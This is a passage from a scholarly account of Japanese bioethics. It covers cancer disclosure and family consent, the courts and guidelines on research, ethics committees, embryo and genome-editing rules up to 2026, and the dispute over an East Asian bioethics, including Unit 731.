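The public wanted doctors to disclose cancer diagnoses before most doctors did so. Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues (2004), in *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, cite polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* in which 59% of respondents in 1989 and 76% in 2000 wanted to be told if they had cancer. In October 2002 the researchers mailed a questionnaire to 443 voters in their forties and fifties in one Tokyo ward, and 246 replied. Of these, 85.4% wanted to know their full diagnosis. More than half wanted to be told before their families, about a third wanted to be told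 together with them, and only about one in ten wanted the family to be told first.

### Self-determination and its critics

According to Akabayashi, the dominant side in the Japanese debate on consent argued from self-determination and the right to know. Their opponents replied that this strong emphasis on the individual did not suit Japan. Masaki, Ishimoto and Asai review several versions of this reply. Some commentators held that Japanese people did not want self-determination, or that it did not apply to matters as serious as life and death. Others held that a person exists as a member of a family and community, so insisting on one's own choice harms others.

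Some evidence suggested that patients preferred to leave decisions to others, a practice known as *omakase*. Asai cites a survey in which about 80% of lung cancer patients who knew their diagnosis left treatment decisions to their doctors. Powell rejects the compromise of asking patients how much they want to know. The question may offend people who expect important things to go unsaid.

Asai accepted that patients may choose to depend on others, and thought this might even be a form of autonomy. But telling the family first denies patients that choice, so he argued that doctors should get a patient's consent before waiving informed consent. He also cited a survey of 300 people in which more than 90% wanted to make their own decisions about end-of-life treatment.

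The two sides disagree mainly about whether families know what patients want. Surveys in the 1990s found that many Japanese people would want to be told if they had cancer but would not want a relative with cancer to be told. The American physician Michael Fetters called this the "cancer disclosure paradox". He thought it reflected growing individualism alongside an older duty to protect one's family, and he described decisions by relatives as "family autonomy". But if most people want to know and most families prefer to conceal, relatives will often override the wishes of the person they are protecting. The Tokyo woman's family may have carried out her wishes faithfully, but no one else had witnessed them.

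Opponents of disclosure also feared that the truth would harm patients. Fumio Yamazaki, a surgeon who campaigned for telling some patients, described an elderly woman in severe pain who kept demanding her diagnosis. When he told her, without using the word "cancer", she stopped speaking for 24 hours, and her eldest son accused him of breaking a promise to the family. Yamazaki could not tell whether she was shocked by the news or furious at having been deceived. Miyata and colleagues cite several studies that found no link between disclosure and mental harm. Yamazaki's single case does not refute those studies, but it helps explain why doctors were afraid.

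Few people now argue that Japan can do without respect for autonomy. Akabayashi and Nakazawa (2022), in *Autonomy in Japan*, reviewed the literature and found that most authors use the Japanese word, *jiritsu*, in Beauchamp and Childress's sense without defining it. Those writing about nursing and palliative care often prefer "relational autonomy", the idea that people form and exercise their choices within their relationships.

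### One diagnosis under four models

Akabayashi developed the family's side of the argument into a theory of consent, partly with the philosopher Yoshinori Hayashi. One of their examples, based on a case from 2010, is Mr K, a 61-year-old executive with advanced cancer of unknown origin. With his wife present, the doctor told him the diagnosis and offered chemotherapy, radiotherapy or surgery. Mr K said he could not decide by himself, and the doctor would not recommend a treatment. His wife consulted a relative who practised medicine, searched the internet, and checked her choice with the doctor. She told her husband that they would start with chemotherapy and that she hoped this was all right, and he nodded.

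Akabayashi and Hayashi call this the soft proxy approach and distinguish it from three others. The same diagnosis would go differently under each:

- **First-person approach:** Mr K hears the options and chooses a treatment himself, however shaken he is.
- **Hard proxy approach:** He formally appoints someone, such as a lawyer, who chooses for him.
- **Soft proxy approach:** He appoints nobody. His wife and the doctor choose, and he confirms their choice.
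- **Family-facilitated approach:** The doctor deals with his wife, she decides, and Mr K accepts the treatment without comment. His silence counts as tacit consent. He might never learn that he has cancer, as in the Tokyo woman's case.

In their view, the family-facilitated approach is legitimate only if patient and family trust each other and the patient identifies more as part of the family than as an individual. After critics pointed out that relatives may disagree, Akabayashi accepted that the family must also be able to reach a decision. Under these conditions, he thinks the approach respects what the American medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino called "a form of autonomy", because it keeps the doctor from imposing a decision and follows the patient's preferences. He does not regard the approach as peculiar to Japan, and another of his cases is a 74-year-old woman in the United States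 whose children insisted that the staff not tell her.

The bioethicist Anita Ho accepts that patients may defer to their families, but wants them to say so, since a controlling family can pass off its control as love. Akabayashi and Hayashi reply that a family can pressure a patient into nodding as easily as it can rely on silence. Expressed consent is therefore not enough to protect a patient, but it can still help. Mr K nodded after hearing his diagnosis, so he knew what he was leaving to his wife. If a patient does not know that she has cancer, her not asking about treatment does not show that she is content for others to decide it.

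Doctors also need to know which patients see themselves in this way. Akabayashi hopes psychologists will one day devise a test, and admits that until then doctors must infer this from questions and the patient's background. The philosopher Laura Specker Sullivan thinks the appeal to autonomy distracts from such facts. In an exchange that Akabayashi and Nakazawa recount, she recommended defending the practice with particular reasons, such as that the doctor knows the patient personally or that the patient expects the family to take part. They answer that she misreads them as universalists, and doubt that particulars can settle the conflict between universal and local standards. Even so, a doctor can check Specker Sullivan's reasons more easily than a patient's conception of the self. *Dynamic axes of informed consent in Japan* (Specker Sullivan, 2017) draws on interviews with 15 Japanese medical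 professionals to challenge the simple contrast between Japan and North America.

### Courts, statutes and payments

Japanese courts based the doctor's duty to explain on the treatment contract and on the patient's right to self-determination, according to *Risk Disclosure in Medical Treatment*. At first they did not extend this duty to cancer. In 1983 a doctor told a nurse with gall bladder cancer that she had gallstones and needed to come into hospital. She did not return until the cancer was inoperable, and she died. In 1995 the Supreme Court found that the doctor had been entitled to withhold the diagnosis if he judged that it could harm her.

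The court was more favourable to patients in two later cases, decided in 2000 and 2001. In one, surgeons gave blood to a Jehovah's Witness who had refused it, without first telling her that the hospital would do so if nothing else could save her life. In the other, a surgeon removed a woman's breast without properly explaining a newer operation that would have preserved it.

In 2002 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that a doctor who does not tell a patient of terminal cancer must contact the family and discuss whether the patient should know. Five years later the Nagoya District Court held that a doctor who has told the patient does not have to inform the family. Masaki and colleagues conclude that doctors must tell either the patient or the family, but have no duty to tell the patient. The old practice of telling the family instead of the patient therefore remained lawful, and the family gained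 a legal claim to the information whenever the patient did not receive it.

Legislators moved cautiously too. In 1995, after two years of discussion, a health ministry council decided against making informed consent a legal requirement because it might damage relations between doctors and patients. The 1997 revision of the Medical Care Act told doctors and other staff to try to give a proper explanation and gain the patient's understanding, but did not mention consent.

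Payments and documentation rules affected more hospitals. From 1996 the ministry let doctors bill the national insurance system for a documented explanation of the diagnosis and treatment plan. Powell thinks this was a strong inducement because the government keeps doctors' fees low. Such explanations are now part of the insured treatment plan at admission and discharge. Akabayashi and Fetters (2000), in *Paying for informed consent*, questioned whether the payment would be enough. A 2003 privacy law let patients see their own records, including the name of their disease.

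Most of these measures came too late to explain the rise in disclosure between 1993 and 1998. The 1995 ruling favoured concealment, and the later rulings and the privacy law came after the rise. The medical association's recommendations came early enough, but Asai thought in 1996 that they had failed to change doctors' attitudes. In his *Commentary on Asai* (1996), Morioka agreed that many doctors still gave too little information.

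The insurance payment and the revised Act both came in the right years to explain the rise. The payment is the likelier cause because it gave hospitals a practical reason to explain and to record that they had. Asai's comparison with drug trials supports this, since consent took hold sooner in trials, where the government required it before accepting results. But the study gives only two endpoints, so the rise may have begun before 1996, and other pressures were growing at the same time. Patients increasingly wanted to know, and Tejima (2006) notes in *Recent Developments concerning a Doctor's Legal Duty of Explanation after Medical Treatment* that malpractice suits doubled in ten years from the 1990s. The gall bladder case may also have influenced doctors despite its outcome, because newspapers had shown their readers that a reassuring lie could lead a patient to miss treatment.

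### What became of the concept in hospitals

The doctor's duty to explain was the part of informed consent that took hold best in Japan, and courts and insurers both reinforced it. The idea that the patient makes the decision took hold less well. Masaki and colleagues suspect that doctors who "do" informed consent do not expect anyone to refuse. They also found in 2014 that Japan had not considered a right to refuse life-sustaining treatment when death was not imminent.

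Hospitals also began to treat getting a signature as an end in itself. When a patient with dementia has no relatives, staff may ask a nursing-home employee, a local official or a relative who has not spoken to the patient for decades to sign the consent form, though none of them is suited to make the decision. Masaki and colleagues argue that doctors in such cases could ethically and legally give beneficial, socially acceptable treatment without any consent, and suspect that staff want the form as protection if something goes wrong. Informed consent was meant to limit doctors' power over patients, but in these cases it only spreads the blame for a bad outcome.

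Not all of this is due to Japanese culture. Masaki and colleagues acknowledge that some American doctors in the 1980s also treated consent as little more than an explanation and a recommendation. American doctors are not always frank about prognosis either. In a 2008 survey of 710 of them, 98% said they told patients when an illness would be fatal, but 57% said they estimated the time left only sometimes, rarely or never.

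Japanese doctors still gave patients and their families different prognoses. In a 1999 survey, more than 60% said they made the prognosis sound better than it was to patients, and more than 40% said they made it sound worse to relatives. This habit may fit patients' wishes better than hiding the diagnosis did. In the 2002 Tokyo survey, half the respondents wanted only a general idea of how long they would live, and fewer than a third wanted to know everything at once.

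## Ethics committees and government research guidelines

A Japanese researcher who wants to test a treatment on patients normally has to show the plan and the consent form to an ethics committee, a group in a hospital or university that reviews research or difficult treatment for ethical problems. Tokushima University's medical school set up Japan's first committee in 1982. By 1992 all 80 medical schools had one, although no government rule required it, as Akabayashi, Slingsby and colleagues (2007) report in *An eight-year follow-up national study*.

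Foreign opinion was part of the reason. Akabayashi explains that Japan imported its research rules because people feared the world would otherwise not respect Japanese research and drugs. In 1995 a third of the medical school committees issued approval certificates for journal editors, so scientists who hoped to publish had a practical reason to want a committee. The schools had also formed a liaison society in 1988 to exchange information, which probably explains why the committees were so similar even though no one oversaw them.

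Hospitals set up ethics committees later. Among those with more than 300 beds, 24.6% had one in 1996 and 52.0% had one in 2002. Between those years, the agency that evaluates Japanese hospitals added ethics committees to its criteria, and ministries issued a series of guidelines that called for them.

When a company wanted government approval for a drug, a trial review committee, separate from the ethics committees, examined the trial under strict health ministry rules. Ethics committees governed themselves and reviewed the remaining research, including studies that university doctors started on their own.

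### Who sat on the committees

All 80 medical schools answered the 1995 survey by Akabayashi and colleagues. Their ethics committees had an average of 10.4 members, including 7.4 from medicine, one from law and 0.5 from philosophy or ethics. This means that about half or more of the committees had no ethicist. Men held 94% of the seats. Only 1.4 members on average came from outside the university, so nearly nine in ten worked for the institution whose research they judged.

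An insider can judge a colleague's plan fairly but may find it awkward to refuse one, and in 1995 most committees regarded their decisions as only advice. That was the answer at 64% of the schools, usually from the committee's chair. By 2002 the share had fallen to 32%, though 18 schools did not reply the second time. The average committee reviewed 5.7 cases a year in the first survey and 51.2 in the second, while its meetings only doubled, from 3.6 to 7.7 a year. Each meeting therefore went from handling one or two cases to six or seven. The surveys did not measure how good the decisions were.

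Government guidelines later called for lay members too. Akabayashi chaired committees without pay, at Kyoto University for four years and the University of Tokyo for sixteen. The lay members he recruited included a retired professor, a school principal, a homemaker and a Buddhist monk. Many candidates asked him what they were supposed to do. One member kept objecting that a consent form was unclear, even after he had suggested many changes, but could not say how to improve it. He gives this as an example of members not understanding their role, but her objection was arguably useful, since a patient who could not follow the form would not have known how to rewrite it either.

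Akabayashi blames the way Japan imported the system. He argues that Americans put lay people on committees because of racial discrimination and weak protection for patients, and that Japan copied the practice without that history. This is only partly convincing, because Japanese patients had their own reasons to want outsiders involved. Prefectural boards had approved sterilizations over patients' objections, and Wada's surgeons had kept other staff away from the heart donor. Akabayashi also mentions that members had very few chances to learn the job, an explanation that doesn't depend on culture.

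Cultural differences are clearer in ethics consultation, another American import, in which specialists advise staff and families on hard cases. Akabayashi describes a study that gave the same case to American and Japanese consultants. A 92-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease kept pulling out her feeding tube, and someone had to decide for her. The Americans set out to contact her grandson, who was working overseas but had the clearest legal standing, and tried to find out what she would have wanted. The Japanese assumed that the daughter-in-law who lived nearby would speak for her, and tried to judge what was in the patient's best interest.

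### Cloning and the "sprout of human life"

The government became more involved after February 1997, when British scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. That September it set up a Bioethics Committee under a science council in the Prime Minister's Office. Most of the committee's 17 members were professors or retired professors. At first it published only summaries of its meetings, without the speakers' names, but by the eighth meeting observers could attend. The members agreed that nobody should clone a human being, and in 2000 the Diet passed the Act on Regulation of Human Cloning Techniques, which bans it.

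They disagreed about embryos. Doctors hoped to repair damaged organs with embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue, but obtaining the cells requires destroying an embryo. In March 2000 a subcommittee proposed allowing this. Its draft called the embryo "the sprout of human life", which deserved careful handling but was at a different stage from a fetus or a person.

Norio Fujisawa, a committee member and scholar of Greek philosophy, thought that an ordinary person might see no difference between a sprout of life and life. The lawyer Ryuichi Ida answered that an embryo was neither a person nor a thing. He added that people who wanted to do embryo research needed, to some degree, a rationale for saying that embryos were not human life. Fujisawa asked whether he meant the old philosophical distinction between potential and actual life, and Ida said yes.

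Ida's remark puts the wish to do the research before the reason for permitting it. Scholars and activists outside the committee similarly complained that it had looked only at short-term usefulness, had paid lip service to ethics, and should have waited for a public discussion. Akabayashi, who analysed the minutes with a colleague, agrees that the draft contained no moral justification and that the decision came without a consensus, but points out that the critics never said how much discussion would be enough.

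He regards the phrase as a typically Japanese way of avoiding conflict through vagueness, since it allowed scientists to do their research while giving opponents the language of respect. But the conditions attached to it were specific. Scientists could use only leftover frozen embryos, and only for basic research, after the couple had consented without payment and an ethics committee had reviewed the work. In 2001 the education ministry issued stem cell guidelines so strict that, in Akabayashi's view, they held the research back.

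In 2004 a government council applied the idea to embryo research in general. According to *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight* (Kamisato and Akutsu, 2026), the council held that an embryo is not a person but deserves special respect because it can become one. Researchers should not normally damage embryos or create them for study, but they may do so if the work could bring scientific or medical benefits, makes scientific sense, is justifiable to society, and has approval from both an ethics committee and the government.

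Akabayashi doubts that this language reflects what Japanese people think. Doctors reported about 182,000 abortions in 2014, when there were about a million births, and he finds it hard to see how a country that accepts these abortions can also insist on respect for an embryo in a dish. He suspects that the debate owed more to Judeo-Christian culture.

### How officials write a guideline

Around 2000 the ministries settled on a standard procedure, which by Akabayashi's account grew out of the brain-death debate and its commission. The recent rules on embryo models, clusters of stem cells that imitate an early embryo, show how it works:

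1. **Panel.** The government appoints scientists, doctors, lawyers and ethicists, with journalists or others to represent the public. For embryos this is the Expert Panel on Bioethics, founded in 2001, which took up embryo models in April 2023.
2. **Draft.** A working group met nine times, and the panel published its report in November 2024. The education ministry then rewrote two existing guidelines to match.
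3. **Public comment.** Officials post a draft and accept written opinions on it for a limited period, such as a month.
4. **Publication.** The ministry publishes the final text online, and the press reports it. The embryo-model rules came out on 13 February 2026 and took effect on 1 April.
5. **Revision.** After some years officials reopen the guideline. The panel named its 2024 report an "interim summary" because it expects to return to the subject as the science advances.

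The public has little influence on this procedure because most people can comment only after a text has been drafted. *Regulating stem cell–based embryo model research in Japan* (Sawai, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) objects that the government in effect treats public comment as public engagement. It contrasts this with a British code on embryo models, whose drafters ran public dialogues, surveys and community events. Such events might attract few people in Japan, where most respondents to the 2002 survey on brain death did not want to take part in discussions of this kind, although that survey asked about a process people already knew was run by experts.

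### Why ministries preferred guidelines to statutes

Most of the resulting rules are administrative guidelines, which ministries issue without a statute or criminal penalty behind them. The table lists the main guidelines, with the laws for comparison.

| Year | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Human cloning | Law |
| 2001 | Genome and gene analysis research | Guideline, three ministries |
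| 2001 | Embryonic stem cells | Guideline, education ministry |
| 2002 | Epidemiological research | Guideline, two ministries |
| 2003 | Clinical research | Guideline, health ministry |
| 2014 | Medical and health research on human subjects | Guideline, two ministries |
| 2017 | Certain clinical trials | Law |
| 2021 | Medical and biological research on human subjects | Guideline, three ministries |
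| 2026 | Embryo models | Revised guidelines, education ministry |
| 2026 | Genome-edited embryos | Law |

Akabayashi attributes the preference to the fact that new laws in Japan are very hard to pass and then very hard to change, while a ministry can adjust a guideline as the science changes. Officials have taken the same approach outside medicine. According to *Co-evolutionary pathways of synthetic biology regulation*, they avoided writing a new law in 2019 by deciding that some gene-edited organisms fell outside the existing law on modified organisms.

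Guidelines take less time than laws, but they still take years. The rules on embryo models came into force three years after the panel's decision. The Diet passed the law on genome-edited embryos about seven years after the panel first called for discussing such a law.

The drawback of this flexibility is that each ministry tends to write its own guideline for each new problem, and researchers have to work out which ones apply. A scientist who works with embryonic stem cells may face separate guidelines for deriving, distributing and using them. *Research ethics consultation* (Yanagawa, Katashima and colleagues, 2018) reports that 74 of the 125 requests for ethical advice handled by Tokushima University Hospital's trial centre between 2012 and 2016 were mainly about whether a plan complied with guidance and regulations.

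Enforcement of the guidelines is also weak. Someone who breaks one may lose public funding, which Akabayashi considers a strict sanction. It probably is for a university laboratory that depends on state grants, but much less so for researchers funded by companies.

### The valsartan scandal

Valsartan is a drug for high blood pressure that Novartis sold as Diovan. In the 2000s five Japanese medical schools ran trials of it with money and staff from Novartis, and published the results in journals including *The Lancet*. Drug companies used early results from trials like these to promote this family of drugs as better than other treatments, as *Changes in Drug Utilization After Publication of Clinical Trials and Drug-Related Scandals* describes.

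The valsartan scandal came to light in 2012. *Payments From Pharmaceutical Companies to Authors Involved in the Valsartan Scandal* reports that a statistician involved in the studies was a Novartis employee, which the papers did not mention, and that there were many cases of fabricated data. The journals retracted the five main papers and three related ones.

All five universities had ethics committees, but a committee that reads a plan before a trial begins cannot spot false figures in the results. The law strictly regulated only trials that a company needed to get a product approved. Other trials, including those of valsartan, which was already on sale, came under guidelines that *Impact of the Clinical Trials Act on Noncommercial Clinical Research in Japan* describes as "not legally enforceable".

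The ministries first issued a stricter guideline, which from December 2014 required monitoring and auditing of trials that doctors start themselves. In 2017 the Diet passed the Clinical Trials Act, which took effect in April 2018. The Act covers only trials of drugs that are unapproved or not approved for the use being tested, and trials funded by the company whose drug is being tested. The government explained this limited scope by saying that excessive regulation could weaken the freedom of research.

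The Act also created a new kind of review board, separate from the ethics committees, and set its membership by law for the first time. Each board needs a medical specialist, a lawyer or bioethicist who understands respect for human rights, and a layperson. Akabayashi found it hard to predict whom the health ministry would accept as a layperson. Some officials thought a retired drug company employee might count as medical personnel, and some thought a homemaker could count as a bioethics specialist if she belonged to the Japan Association for Bioethics.

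Statutes can change too. In June 2024 the Diet narrowed the Act, according to the official outline, *再生医療等の安全性の確保等に関する法律及び臨床研究法の一部を改正する法律（令和６年法律第51号）の概要* (2024). Doctors who study a drug outside its approved use no longer fall under the strict rules if the risk is no higher than in approved use. Such use is common in cancer and children's medicine. The change took seven years, which is slow, but some guidelines have taken at least as long to revise.

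### University departments and paid research on ethics

These panels and boards needed people who knew the subject. By 2000, medical schools throughout Japan taught medical ethics, but at first the teachers came from forensic medicine, public health or philosophy. The new departments at Kyoto and Tokyo gave the field its own full-time posts.

Scientists and ethicists were not used to working together. At a 1992 seminar in Fukui, which Hoshino (1992) introduces in *Historical Background on Bioethics in Medical Genetics*, an American participant repeated a joke that at bioethics conferences in the United States, the eminent scientists speak early and then leave or fall asleep. The participant asked how things worked in Japan. The speaker Kiyoshi Aoki answered that at a typical Japanese meeting, scientists reported their progress without mentioning ethics, ethicists then gave their opinions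 of what they had heard, and the two groups had little discussion.

Government funding was supposed to bring the two sides closer. In 1990 the American part of the Human Genome Project set aside money for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Japan joined the project the following year, but spent most of its ELSI money on explaining genetics to the public. The term entered Japanese science policy in 2004, and small ELSI groups later formed within large national projects on neuroscience and regenerative medicine. In 2020 a state agency opened a funding programme for ELSI research, and the Diet amended the basic law on science to include the humanities and social sciences.

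Some Japanese scholars of science and society distrust this support. Government plans have presented ethical issues as problems to solve so that the public will accept a new technology. On this view of ELSI, ethicists start work after the decision to develop the technology has been made, and scientists can leave the ethics to somebody else. A researcher funded to solve such problems is also badly placed to report that one of them has no solution.

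Akabayashi sees the same funding as a sign that bioethics had earned a respected place in research. He has a stake as a professor of bioethics, but the critics have one too, because they want a larger role for their own subject. Ida's remark about needing a rationale gives the critics some support. Official panels have also recommended bans, though nobody on the cloning panel was asking for permission.

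### Embryo models and edited embryos in 2026

The embryo-model rules that took effect in April 2026 are looser than those for real embryos. Kamisato and Akutsu, who helped develop the rules, explain that the panel did not think current models could grow into a baby, even in a womb. An ethics committee must review every project. Researchers must also notify the government, but they do not need its approval. Nobody may transfer a model into a human or animal womb. The working group wanted to limit how long scientists could grow a model, but the panel dropped the limit and asked scientists to choose the shortest period their research needs.

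This leaves much to the committees, which must judge whether an embryo model is coming too close to a real embryo. Sawai and colleagues doubt that committees that review all kinds of life science research are ready to make that judgment. Kamisato and Akutsu defend the rules but want the government to send experts to help the committees.

The government stopped relying on guidelines alone for genome-edited embryos. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025) reports that in 2019, after gene-edited twins were born in China, the Expert Panel on Bioethics called for discussion of a law. The guidelines already prohibited putting an edited embryo into a womb, but they carried no penalty. On 17 July 2026 the Diet passed a law that punishes this with up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. Basic research remains legal, but Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill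 to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that scientists must submit a plan and wait 60 days before starting, and that the government can order them to change or stop the research.

Under the law, ministers will write new guidelines for edited embryos, which researchers will have a legal duty to follow. Other embryo research stays under guidelines without that legal force. 日本時事新聞's *ゲノム編集胚の規制法施行に向け、ヒト胚・ES細胞など5指針を改正し1指針を廃止 11月30日まで意見募集* (2026) describes the ministries' drafts, open to public comment until 30 November 2026, which would revise five guidelines and abolish a sixth. Under one draft, a scientist who kept an ordinary research embryo beyond the 14-day limit would have the breach publicly announced, while one who implanted an edited embryo could go to prison under the law.

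The Diet has mostly reserved statutes for acts that hardly anyone defends, such as cloning people, and for fields where a scandal has already happened. The new law and the revised guidelines take effect in July 2027. Until then, researchers and their ethics committees have to work out which one covers each project.

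## The dispute over a Japanese or Asian bioethics

After American bioethics reached Japan's universities and medical schools, some scholars asked whether its principles suited the country. The most prominent was Hyakudai Sakamoto, a philosopher at Nihon University and the founding chairman of the Japan Association for Bioethics. He came to think that East Asia needed its own bioethics, but several younger colleagues strongly disagreed.

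### Sakamoto's case for an East Asian bioethics

Sakamoto (1995) recalled in *New Initiatives in East Asian Bioethics* that the association at first followed Euro-American principles, until the dispute over brain death made some members doubt that those principles fitted Japan. In 1992 Sakamoto and the Chinese philosopher Qiu Renzong chaired a session on medical ethics in Beijing. The Japanese speakers mostly took a Euro-American viewpoint, while the Chinese spoke about their own tradition. Afterwards the two men planned an association for East Asian bioethics, which held its first conference in Beijing in November 1995. Its founders treated East Asia as one region united by the culture of Chinese characters, and held that a bioethics rooted in a region's way of thinking need not be universal.

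Sakamoto set out the philosophy in his keynote address, published as *Foundations of East Asian Bioethics* (1996). In his account, Western bioethics grew out of alarm about new technology in the 1960s. Westerners judged a technology by whether it protected human beings, and soon took this to mean protecting human rights. He thought these rights rested on Kant's idea of the person as a rational being with a special dignity, and on a "frontier mentality" that entitled people to conquer nature.

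Sakamoto thought that this approach ran into trouble in the 1980s. In 1982 the Council of Europe declared that human rights include the right to inherit genes that nobody has artificially changed. But doctors then began to plan gene therapy, which changes a patient's genes to help the patient, so human rights seemed to conflict with human happiness. This example is weak, because most gene therapy alters cells that the patient's children do not inherit. His environmental example is stronger, because pollution may harm people who have not been born yet, and rules about patient consent do not protect them.

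Sakamoto held that many Asians had only a weak sense of human rights and no theory to support it, because Taoism, Confucianism and Buddhism had taught them to value nature, the community and mutual aid above the individual. He therefore wanted an East Asian bioethics to take "harmony" as its key word and balance individual autonomy with a "new holistic paternalism". He expected critics to object that bioethicists had already rejected paternalism, and answered that genetics and the environmental crisis required some form of it. He accepted that human rights worked well in Western legal systems and wanted to make the Western and Asian outlooks compatible. By November 1997 his position had hardened. Morioka reported that he told the Japan association that Asian bioethics should "deny" fundamental human rights because they originated in the West.

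Sakamoto did not explain who would decide what harmony requires when a patient disagrees with the family or the doctor. Takemi's ethics "prior to rights and duties" also left open who decides in such cases, and in a hospital it is likely to be the senior doctor.

### Morioka's reply

Morioka had heard an early version of this argument at a seminar in Fukui in November 1993. He asked some foreign scholars there about it and was surprised that a few found it similar to his own talk because both men had stressed culture. In *Letter from Kyoto* (1994), he explained that his view differed because he wanted doctors to respect local traditions but did not believe in a single Eastern one.

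Sakamoto claimed that Eastern people never separated body from mind, and so could not accept brain death. Morioka answered that Buddhists in Sri Lanka and South-East Asia traditionally believe that the soul leaves the body at death, which separates the two. He added that between 20% and 30% of Koreans were Christian, and that some Japanese people who answered his own questionnaire located the essence of a human being in the mind. Sakamoto feared that a universal bioethics would suppress Asia, and Morioka similarly feared that an Eastern bioethics would suppress the differences within Asia.

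Morioka (2004), in *Cross-cultural Approaches to the Philosophy of Life in the Contemporary World*, pointed out that surgeons in Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines were already transplanting organs from brain-dead donors in the 1980s. Japan's resistance to brain death, Sakamoto's main example of the Asian mind, therefore set Japan apart from its neighbours as well as from the West. Brain death also met resistance in the West, where a Danish ethics committee concluded in 1989 that it should not count as death, though the Danish parliament rejected the committee's report.

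Morioka also denied that human rights were foreign to Japan. In 1874 Taisuke Itagaki began the Freedom and People's Rights Movement, and some of its members went to prison or died for it. In 1922 the Buraku, a community that other Japanese treated as outcasts, demanded civil rights in the name of freedom and equality. Macer mentions the nineteenth-century philosopher Nakae Chomin, who reinterpreted Confucianism to include popular sovereignty and democratic equality. Morioka thought such rights matter most to people without power, and that those who have power tend to forget them.

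His claim that the campaigners of the early 1970s demanded rights is less well supported. Disabled activists did claim a right to live, but many women's groups avoided speaking of a right to abortion. Their campaigns are better evidence for his other point, that people within one culture disagree. Sakamoto's argument from origins fails in any case, because Buddhism and Confucianism also came to Japan from abroad.

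### Tsuchiya and Unit 731

Tsuchiya rejected Asian values too, but he did not think Japan could simply import Western principles, because they came out of a particular history. Informed consent, for example, goes back to the Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote after examining the crimes of Nazi doctors. Japan had never examined its own doctors' crimes, and Tsuchiya thought Japanese principles had to start with that examination.

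Unit 731 was a Japanese army unit in occupied north-east China that officially worked on epidemic prevention and water supply. According to *Why Japanese doctors performed human experiments in China 1933-1945* (Tsuchiya, 2000), its staff killed at least 3,000 prisoners, most of them Chinese. They infected prisoners with plague, cholera and other diseases, tested unproven vaccines on them, and gave them severe frostbite to try out treatments. At army hospitals, surgeons practised amputations on healthy prisoners and then killed them.

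Most of the researchers were lecturers and associate professors from leading medical schools. In a Japanese medical department, one head professor controlled everyone's career, and a junior who refused to go to China risked losing his own career. The professors received research equipment in return for sending their best people. In China, the researchers had high salaries, good food and Japan's most luxurious laboratories.

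After the war the United States protected the leaders in exchange for their data, and only the Soviet Union put some members on trial. Many of the researchers became professors and deans. Tsuchiya's *In The Shadow of the Past Atrocities* (2003) argued that Japanese doctors then dared not use the phrase "human experimentation", because it might bring up a senior professor's past. Abuses continued. Between 1952 and 1956 Juko Katsura of Niigata University and his juniors injected 118 psychiatric patients with the microbe that causes scrub typhus, and eight of them died, one by suicide. The experiments were part of a project funded by the US Army. Tsuchiya complained that Japanese ethicists cited the Nuremberg Code without seeing that it applied to their own country.

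Tsuchiya blamed harmony and respect for authority for both the massacre and the silence after it, and found it shameful that supporters of an East Asian bioethics never mentioned either. Morioka (2000), in *Commentary on Tsuchiya*, agreed. He observed that Japanese bioethicists had no harmony among themselves, because professors born around the time of the war tended to like Asian values while younger researchers preferred individualism.

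Tsuchiya's explanation of the massacre is hard to establish. German doctors committed similar crimes without a Confucian upbringing, and Tsuchiya also lists war, racism, secrecy and money among the causes. The postwar silence also served American interests. The crimes did not follow from a different standard of medical ethics either, since Powell reports that the unit's founder, Shiro Ishii, told new staff that their work was "completely opposite" to a doctor's duty. However, Tsuchiya's objection to Sakamoto can rest on the smaller claim that a research subject needs someone who will contradict the professor, and that an ethic of harmony discourages this.

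The silence was mainly within the medical profession. Dickinson (2007), in *Biohazard*, argues that stories of Japanese "forgetfulness" are only half true, because the Japanese public discussed the experiments widely. Seiichi Morimura's *The Devil's Gluttony* (1981) sold more than three million copies, according to Yang and Wang (2026), in *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*. They add that doctors joined the research in large numbers only after 2000, and that Japanese scholars have since published more than 400 papers and reports. But Tokuda (2020), in *Japan's lack of accountability for conducting research on deadly pathogens*, writes that medical students and residents in Japan received no ethics teaching based on Unit 731.

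### Macer's surveys

Sakamoto and Morioka both made claims about what ordinary people think, and Darryl Macer of the University of Tsukuba collected data on it. In 1993 he and his collaborators ran the International Bioethics Survey in ten countries and territories: Australia, Hong Kong, India, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Russia, Singapore and Thailand. *International Perceptions and Approval of Gene Therapy* describes a questionnaire with 150 questions, 35 of which let people give reasons in their own words. The researchers mailed it to members of the public in seven of these countries and also surveyed university students and high school teachers. The Japanese public sample included people from 33 of the country's 47 prefectures.

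Macer's first report, *High Acceptance of Genetic Screening and Gene Therapy in Japan and Australasia*, shows that most people in Japan, Australia and New Zealand accepted genetic screening and gene therapy but rejected genetic enhancement. Comparisons with surveys elsewhere found that people in Japan, Europe and Oceania were reserved about enhancement, such as using genes to raise intelligence, while people in China, India and Thailand were much more enthusiastic. Macer found that the reasons people gave varied at least as much within Japan as within other countries. He concluded that individual attitudes in Japan differed little from those in the West, and that bioethics had advanced hesitantly in Japan because of how Japanese society was organized.

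This is evidence against Sakamoto's idea of a shared East Asian outlook, and it comes from genetics, where he had thought Asian ideas most necessary. But the survey could not test all his claims, because it collected individual opinions, and a person who gives their own opinion on a form might still defer to their family in hospital. In the study of American and Japanese ethics consultants, the two groups chose different relatives to speak for the same patient, which suggests that practice can differ even where opinions do not.

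### The UNESCO declaration and Akabayashi's objection

In 2005 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights as a framework for every country. The declaration gives the welfare of the individual priority over the sole interest of science or society, and calls for due regard for cultural diversity. It also states that no agreement by a community, leader or other authority can replace an individual's informed consent. That rule is hard to reconcile with the family-facilitated approach, in which a patient's silence counts as consent.

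Akabayashi, who developed that approach, sat on UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee. He left almost every discussion feeling that people had advocated universal human rights superficially. He doubted that the language of rights and justice reflected what Africans and Asians thought, and said it did not reflect his own thinking. He also objected that the editors of a 2014 handbook on global bioethics had used the declaration as their main reference and described it as covering all cultures.

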